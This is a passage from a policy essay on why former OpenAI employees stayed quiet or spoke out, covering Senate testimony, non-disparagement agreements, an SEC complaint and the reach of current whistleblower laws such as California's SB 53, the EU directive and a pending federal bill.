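Sutskever is the most instructive case. He gave no reasons when he left in 2024, six months after sending the directors his 52-page memo, Business Insider noted. He praised the company and said he was confident that its leaders would build safe AGI. In May 2026 he confirmed in court that the memo had accused Altman of habitual lying, Fortune (2026) reported. Anyone who relied on his farewell would have badly misjudged what he had thought of Altman months earlier.

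Sutskever might have changed his mind in those months, since he had come to believe that OpenAI would fall apart without Altman. But he was famous and journalists wanted to hear from him, so public interest was not enough to make a senior founder speak. Piper reported that he had a mutual non-disparagement agreement, and he was about to start a competitor, so we can't tell whether the agreement or the new company kept him quiet. Musk's lawyers got him to explain himself because a court could compel him to answer.

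Murati fits the same pattern. She thanked Altman when she resigned in September 2024, and the public learned the substance of her complaints mainly through the lawsuit. Leike criticised OpenAI before joining its main rival as an employee. Working for a competitor evidently doesn't rule out criticism, though founding one may give a person more reason to avoid a public fight. With only a few founders to compare, this explanation is the most plausible but unproven.

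Public interest after ChatGPT only partly explains why safety staff who left later spoke out. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but the main wave of their criticism began in May 2024, when reporters exposed the exit agreements. Public interest probably did increase the reward for speaking. In 2021, a resignation post by a researcher as junior as Coxon would not have reached 100 million people, and a senator would have been much less likely to answer it.

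Larger equity stakes should have discouraged former staff from speaking while OpenAI was threatening those stakes. A researcher with $2 million at risk has more reason to keep quiet than one with a small stake in an obscure company. Someone who has already sold enough equity to live on can speak more easily, but Kokotajlo was not in that position, since almost all of his family's wealth was at stake. After OpenAI withdrew the threat, later critics could speak and keep their vested units, though the company still controlled when former staff could sell.

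Legal help probably mattered more to employees than to founders. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, represented people behind the 2024 letter without charge and later represented the former employees who filed the court brief. A junior researcher in 2021 would have found it much harder to get such help, especially under an agreement whose existence had to be kept secret. But the Amodeis had lawyers when they negotiated their exit, so a lack of legal advice does not explain their silence.

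Each public resignation may also have made the next one easier. When Kokotajlo refused to sign, he could not know how OpenAI would react. Two years later, Robinson could see that many people had criticised the company and found other work. This would help to explain why public criticism continued after the news about the exit agreements had faded, but nobody has asked enough former employees about their reasons to say how much this effect mattered.

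### What it still costs to speak

Most of the later critics were no more specific than Amodei had been, probably because the confidentiality duty still covered the meetings and internal tests they would have needed to describe. The best exceptions got around that duty in unusual ways: reporters published the exit agreements, Microsoft confirmed the test in India, and a court took testimony from Campbell and Sutskever.

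Aschenbrenner says OpenAI punished him even for raising concerns privately with its board. In June 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the company had given him a formal warning after he sent directors a memo about its weak security. OpenAI later fired him, alleging a leak. He said he had shared a harmless planning document with outside researchers for comment. The company denied that his concerns, including those he took to the board, had led to his dismissal.

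An outsider can't settle that dispute without the documents. If his account is right, sending directors a dated memo could damage a career, even though it seems the most responsible way to raise a concern. The people who left in 2020–2021 did not face that particular risk, because OpenAI could no longer dismiss them.

Altman explained the departures by saying that his "vibes" did not suit much of traditional AI safety work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. He may well have clashed with some researchers over temperament. But his explanation leaves out computing power, release decisions and the closure of safety teams, the parts of their complaints that a board could investigate.

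OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers around the start of October 2026 shows how little outsiders can learn when a company enforces confidentiality. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) quotes a statement in which OpenAI accused them of having "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". OpenAI did not say what the information was or which outside AI safety organisation had allegedly received it. The researchers may have exposed valuable secrets for no good reason, or they may have been asking for help with a danger their managers had dismissed.

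Those who signed the 2024 letter asked companies to let staff take concerns to an independent organisation with relevant expertise. If OpenAI had agreed on one in advance, the three researchers would have known whether they could safely consult it, and the board could have asked it what the researchers had reported.

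## What regulators could not learn, and what staff may now tell them

Congress can order a company to hand over documents and make its former employees testify under oath. OpenAI's donors and job applicants had no such power, and its directors could not force anyone who had left to talk. But senators have to know whom to call and what to ask, and for two years after the departures they had little reason to think about OpenAI. When a Senate subcommittee held its first big hearing on ChatGPT and similar systems in May 2023, its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, said the hearing could not have happened a year earlier, because the technology had not yet "burst into public consciousness".

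### The hearing of May 2023

*Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, lists three witnesses: Sam Altman, Christina Montgomery of IBM, and Gary Marcus, a retired psychology professor and frequent critic of the AI industry. Only Altman had worked at OpenAI. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, added letters from outside groups to the record, including one from a member of the union at Google's parent company, but none from a former OpenAI employee.

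Altman told the senators several things about his company that they could not check from their seats:

- A nonprofit governed OpenAI, and its mission and charter drove what it did.
- Before releasing any new system, OpenAI tested it extensively and brought in outside experts for reviews and independent audits. It had spent more than six months on GPT-4.
- He had no equity in OpenAI and was "paid enough for health insurance".

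Someone with inside knowledge could have responded to each statement with a better question. Microsoft had tested an early GPT-4 in India without waiting for the joint safety board. A senator who knew this would have asked who could overrule the testers, though Microsoft's test doesn't make Altman's account of OpenAI's own testing false. When asked about equity, Altman did not mention that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund.

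The people who left in 2020–2021 could not have known about either of these, which came later, but they did know about the charter. By Dario Amodei's account, Microsoft's 2019 contract contained a veto that gutted one of the charter's main promises, and a committee could have asked OpenAI for the contract. Marcus, an outsider, came fairly close to this problem when he told the senators that OpenAI was now largely beholden to Microsoft and that "missions drift", but he had no clause to cite.

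Chris Coons, a Democrat, asked how OpenAI decides that a model is safe enough to release. Altman replied that a model had to meet "a bar of safety", and that during the six months of work on GPT-4 OpenAI had also been deciding what the standards would be. So OpenAI had set the standards after it finished training the model. That may have been unavoidable with a new technology, but it is the kind of decision a former head of safety could have explained to the committee.

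The senators mostly treated Altman as an adviser. Dick Durbin could not recall large companies ever coming before them to "plead with us to regulate them". John Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer the rules he was proposing. Altman said he loved his job, and offered to send the names of qualified people. He also promised Kennedy a list of tests for dangerous abilities.

Altman also asked for a licensing agency and independent audits, which would have made the senators less dependent on his word, but Congress created neither.

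Much of what senators believed about OpenAI also came from private meetings. At a later hearing, Blumenthal recalled Altman sitting in his office, describing an earlier version of the technology and assuring him that there would be safeguards and "red teams", people who attack a system to find its flaws (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*).

The staff who left also had access to the government. Jack Clark joined the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the president, in 2022. In July 2023 Amodei testified before Blumenthal's subcommittee as chief executive of Anthropic. His prepared testimony was about the dangers of AI, such as help with making biological weapons, and how the government could test for them. The committee customarily swears in its witnesses, so a senator who knew about the quarrel could have asked him about it under oath. At that time Amodei was still telling interviewers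 that he had left to work with people he trusted, which gave the senators no hint that there was a quarrel to ask about.

### What former insiders added in September 2024

Sixteen months later, the same subcommittee heard from Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member; William Saunders, who had worked at OpenAI for three years; Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google; and David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta. Hawley said that the committee had heard many promises from executives with money at stake and would now start to test those promises.

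| Subject | What the witnesses told the senators | Already public? |
|---|---|---|
| Security | For long periods Saunders or hundreds of other engineers could have got round access controls and stolen GPT-4 | Only in general terms |
| Safety review | Microsoft released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without the joint safety board's approval | Yes, since June 2024 |
| Release dates | OpenAI launched GPT-4o, its voice assistant, the day before a Google event, and insiders doubted that it had fully kept its safety commitments | Mostly, since July 2024 |
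| Research on control | The Superalignment team no longer existed, and its leaders had left after struggling to get resources | Yes, since May 2024 |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | The expert who ran OpenAI's new testing programme had moved to another job | Yes |

The most useful new claim was about security. *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) gave no dates, but the committee could have asked OpenAI when it found the weaknesses, how many accounts had access and whether anyone had exploited them. Leopold Aschenbrenner had already complained that OpenAI's security was weak, but Saunders described what the weakness would have let an employee do.

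Toner was more cautious. Blumenthal acknowledged that there were limits on what she could discuss, and she answered him with incidents that reporters had already written about. Her Senate testimony as a former director therefore relied largely on earlier disclosures by people such as Daniel Kokotajlo. She confirmed them and explained why they mattered.

Hawley read Altman's 2023 statement about testing back to her and asked whether it was accurate. She thought it could be called accurate, but she wanted to know how much testing was enough, who decided and under what pressure. A safety team might help design a product from the start, or it might receive the product a couple of weeks before launch with orders to do what it could. Altman's statement would be true in both cases. Even when a company tells the truth, outsiders need someone inside to tell them what to ask next.

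The witnesses also described things that regulators could not have learned by requesting documents. Toner thought insiders and the public differed most over artificial general intelligence, which many outsiders regarded as science fiction or marketing while some people at the labs expected it within one to three years. She had also heard employees at several companies ask for outside rules that would help them slow down. Harris described a joke he knew from at least two of the largest technology companies, in which regulators are a bear chasing the industry and a company only has to outrun its slowest competitor.

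Saunders told the senators that if they wanted insiders to talk to them, they should provide a clear point of contact and legal protection. In her written testimony, Toner (2024) asked for channels for safety concerns that existing whistleblower law does not cover. She also asked for independent audits, because without them lawmakers "are forced to rely on companies' own representations".

### Former OpenAI staff in government bodies

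Governments can also learn about a lab by hiring its former employees. In 2024 Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, was head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and Jade Leung, also formerly of OpenAI, was chief technology officer of its British counterpart. That summer OpenAI agreed to let the American institute test its models before and after release, as did Anthropic, which Christiano's former colleagues had founded.

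Neither official had said publicly whether they had signed OpenAI's exit agreement. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* named both and argued that the public could hardly trust people to evaluate a company they had promised never to criticise.

A commenter on the post described how the promise might influence an honest official. The official might worry that a test report harsher on OpenAI than on its competitors would count as disparagement. She might also expect OpenAI to find a way to cost her money if she annoyed the company, whether or not the report broke the agreement. Even if she could truthfully swear that none of this had affected her work, others would be unwise to take her word for it.

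The secrecy made this worse than an ordinary conflict of interest such as owning shares in a company, where an official can declare the shares, sell them or stay out of decisions about the company. An official who has promised to hide an agreement's existence cannot declare it without breaking it, so her own employer may not know about it.

Jacob Hilton replied that he would be surprised if such people felt constrained in their official work, since most of these jobs do not involve publicly criticising companies. He added that several of the jobs require people to sell or donate their equity in AI labs, which removes the company's easiest way to punish them. He made an exception for anyone whose role includes unofficial public commentary about labs.

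After others objected, Hilton conceded that his first comment had come across too strongly. He called it "highly inappropriate" for OpenAI to have used the agreements so widely, and thought they did more damage when the signer was prominent and credible. He also disclosed a financial interest in OpenAI.

Hilton is probably right about published test results, because a routine technical report is hard to describe as calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. But officials do much of their work in private, where a former insider's most valuable advice to a minister might be not to accept OpenAI's account of its own procedures without checking it. Saying so would disparage OpenAI to a third party, and the clause made no exception for conversations with politicians. Hilton's reply also does not help the public, who could not tell whether an official was bound by the clause.

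Little is known about their release. Neither Christiano nor Leung had reported being released when the post appeared, and Kelsey Piper could only guess that they were free to speak. Geoffrey Irving, who had never signed, was then research director at the British institute, so at least one senior person there could speak.

Some commenters thought the episode called for better rules and did not want to accuse individuals of a breach of trust without evidence. They suggested that everyone taking an independent post of this kind should state that they have no conflicting legal obligations and follow the same policy on selling equity. A government could go further at almost no cost by asking every candidate whether any contract limits what they may say about a company they will assess. A candidate who could not answer would have to get a release from the company before starting.

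### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

In July 2024 OpenAI's contracts came before the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets and has no responsibility for AI safety. The SEC pays informants between 10 and 30 percent of what it collects in large cases, and it has an unusually strong rule against silencing them. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, known as Rule 21F-17, prohibits any action that impedes a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law. This includes threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement.

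A letter dated 1 July, written for "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers, urged SEC chairman Gary Gensler to enforce this rule against OpenAI. It referred to a formal complaint they had already filed, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The Decoder's *Whistleblowers urge swift SEC action against OpenAI's alleged employee silencing tactics* reports that they alleged OpenAI made staff give up any whistleblower reward and get the company's permission before reporting problems to the authorities.

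The allegation about rewards is easier to support, because the waiver is in the 2024 release that Vox published. The SEC had also set a recent precedent in September 2023, when it penalised Monolith Resources, a private energy and technology company, because its separation agreements had made some departing employees give up their rewards (SEC, 2023). The SEC treated the loss of the money as an obstacle to reporting in itself.

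The allegation about permission is harder to assess. The 2024 release let employees report OpenAI to a government agency, so this part of the complaint would have to rest on other contracts or older versions of the release.

Monolith paid $225,000 without admitting or denying the findings. That is less than a year's base salary for the OpenAI engineer in the earlier example, so a similar penalty would not have deterred OpenAI. Monolith had also told former employees that the agreements did not limit their right to a reward. A similar notice from OpenAI in 2021 would have alerted former employees to a problem with agreements they had promised never to mention.

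Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican who has campaigned against such agreements for more than a decade, obtained a copy of the letter. On 1 August Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman and gave him two weeks to answer three questions:

1. Had OpenAI removed the restrictive terms from its agreements, and could he see the new versions?
2. How many employees had asked since the start of 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and had OpenAI allowed it?
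3. How many SEC investigations had OpenAI faced in that time, and how had they ended?

The question about requests was well chosen, because if employees really had needed permission, OpenAI should have had records of them asking for it. But an answer of zero could have meant either that nobody had anything to report or that nobody dared to ask.

OpenAI appears to have faced no penalty over the agreements. Action by the SEC would have had limited reach, because its rule protects only reports about securities. The rule would cover an employee who told the SEC that OpenAI had misled investors about a model's safety, but not one who reported a dangerous model that OpenAI had described truthfully to investors.

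### What staff may report today

California's SB 53 has been in force since the start of 2026. In the European Union, a 2019 directive on whistleblowers has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The main federal proposal in the United States, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, is not law.

| | California's SB 53 | EU whistleblower directive | Federal bill (not law) |
|---|---|---|---|
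| Who has protection | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former staff, applicants, contractors and shareholders who learn of a breach through work | People who develop or deploy AI |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | Breaches of the AI Act | Security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, and failures to deal with a substantial and specific danger |
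| To whom | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate | An internal channel or a public authority, and in limited cases the public | Congress, the Justice Department or a manager |
| Remedy | A lawsuit, with legal fees if the employee wins | Compensation and other remedies under national law | Reinstatement and double back pay |

**California.** The terms in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) are narrower than they sound. The law applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction,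 carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

The act protects only lab employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). An engineer who builds products and notices a danger by chance probably does not qualify. Because the definition refers to employees, it is unclear whether the act covers someone who has already resigned.

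An older California law fills part of this gap. It protects any employee who reports to the government what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of law, including a breach of SB 53. The product engineer is therefore unprotected mainly when she reports a danger that breaks no law.

SB 53 could have its greatest effect inside companies. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must give covered staff an anonymous way to report concerns, update the person who reported every month, and send summaries to officers and directors every quarter, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). OpenAI's board had no comparable source in 2020, when Amodei asked without success to report to it directly. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) welcomes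 the channel and the requirement to remind employees of their rights, though it criticises the whistleblower rules overall.

The public gains less from SB 53. The law exempts employees' reports from California's public records law, so a job applicant could not request them. SB 53 also does not protect someone who takes a concern to a newspaper.

The European Union's directive covers far more people, including former employees. It also prevents a company from using a confidentiality agreement against someone who had reasonable grounds to believe disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach. If the employee suffers afterwards, the employer has to prove this was not retaliation. An employee may go public if the authorities fail to act within three months, or six in some cases, or if the public is in imminent danger.

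However, the protection applies only to reports of a breach. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Hiding a failed safety test from the European Commission could break these rules, but misleading a colleague in an argument about strategy would not.

Anyone can send a report to the Commission's AI Office, which opened an online tool for this in November 2025. But the directive works through national laws, so its protection also depends on where a person works. A researcher in Dublin would be in a much better position than a colleague in San Francisco, who would find it hard to use Irish or French employment law against an American employer.

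Senator Grassley and five other senators from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on 15 May 2025 (U.S. Senate, 2025). Its most important provision would protect staff who report a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger, even if no one has broken a law. An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department and could sue in federal court if the department did not act. The bill would also stop companies from making staff sign these rights away (congress.wiki, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*).

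Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, think the bill meets most of the requirements of a strong law, but warn that it could leave out contractors a lab hires to test its models. It could also fail to protect employees who report violations of state AI laws. The second gap would matter a good deal in California, where SB 53 contains many of the duties a safety researcher might see her employer break.

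The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups backed the bill in a letter to the committee responsible for it. But LegisLetter's *S. 1792* still listed it in committee in June 2026, more than a year after its introduction. The bill has not become law since, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

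Protection could also come as part of a larger law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) has a section against retaliation and others on transparency and independent audits, but it is a discussion draft from June, open for comment, and gives nobody any rights.

In October 2024 OpenAI published a policy that sets out how staff can report concerns internally and confirms that they may go to government agencies. In the same month Anthropic promised in its scaling policy that staff could anonymously report breaches of that policy. It also promised that no non-disparagement clause would stop people from raising safety concerns publicly or from revealing that the clause existed. On paper, Anthropic's promise about these clauses gives former employees more freedom to speak publicly than SB 53 does.

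But companies can rewrite their policies, and Anthropic has since revised this one. No regulator enforces a policy for the employee who relies on it. The policies also leave little room for outside experts. OpenAI complained that the three researchers it dismissed in 2026 had gone outside its established procedures.

### Three grievances under today's law

The people who left in 2020–2021 reportedly had three main grievances: OpenAI had broken a promise in its charter, its leaders were dishonest, and it was releasing products too quickly. Suppose a safety researcher at OpenAI found evidence of the same conduct today and wanted to report it.

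A safety employee at OpenAI today would have more protection than those who left in 2020–2021, partly because the company has grown. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations, roughly one three-hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Even if California had passed the same law in 2019, it would not have applied to OpenAI when the Amodeis resigned.

Suppose an employee finds that a contract with an investor contradicts the charter, as Amodei believed Microsoft's did. SB 53 would not normally protect her for reporting it, because breaking the charter does not in itself breach the act, and an investor's veto over mergers does not by itself put 50 people in danger. The federal bill would not help much either unless the contract broke a federal law. European law does not require a company to keep a promise to assist its rivals.

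She might still find a way to report the contract. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so she could report the contract if OpenAI had repeated the promise there. She could also argue that OpenAI had misused charitable assets. California's attorney general supervises charities, and the state's older whistleblower law would protect her if she had reasonable cause to believe that OpenAI had broken charity law. But she would probably need a lawyer to tell her this, and she still could not safely show the contract to a donor.

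**Dishonest leadership** is the hardest grievance to report safely. A chief executive probably breaks no law by falsely telling a vice president that a contract contains no veto, or by accusing two colleagues of plotting and then denying having said it.

SB 53 forbids a developer to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or how it manages them, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The act does not expressly limit this ban to public statements, so a researcher could argue that a developer broke it if an executive falsely told the board that the lawyers had excused a powerful new model from safety review. No court appears to have decided whether the ban covers what executives tell their own directors. A lie to investors might also be a matter for the SEC.

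However, Amodei complained of a pattern of deception, and many of the alleged deceptions concerned jobs, loyalties and internal promises. An employee who reported twenty of them together might be legally protected for only one or two. Today's law therefore gives the least protection to employees who report the grievance Amodei put first in his 2026 interview with Bloomberg.

The researcher's position is much better if she wants to report **a rushed commercial release**, but it depends on what was rushed. If OpenAI skipped a test that its published framework required, or released a new frontier model without publishing the required report on its risks, it broke SB 53, and she could report it to the attorney general. She could also report a lawful release if she had reasonable cause to believe that it created a specific and substantial danger of a catastrophe.

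She would have no such protection if the company merely worked too fast. In July 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI's safety team had sped through its tests of GPT-4o to meet a launch date, and Grassley's letter quoted employees who said the company had "squeezed" the process. If a framework requires a test but doesn't say how long it should take, a company can rush the test and still comply. Companies also write their own frameworks, so employees at a careless lab that promises little have less to report than those at a cautious lab that promises more. The AI Act is stronger here, because its duty to assess serious risks does not depend on what a company has promised. The federal bill could also help if employees had warned of a substantial danger and managers had ignored them.

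Even if SB 53 had covered the concerns of those who left in 2020–2021, it would not have protected all of them. Daniela Amodei and Christiano would probably qualify under its definition because of their safety work. Tom Brown and Benjamin Mann, engineers on GPT-3, might not, and Jared Kaplan was a consultant. All of them would also have had weaker protection after resigning, since the act may not cover former employees. A researcher with the same worries today would do better to report them before resigning. If she uses the anonymous channel, OpenAI's directors should receive a summary within about three months, while she is still there to answer their questions.
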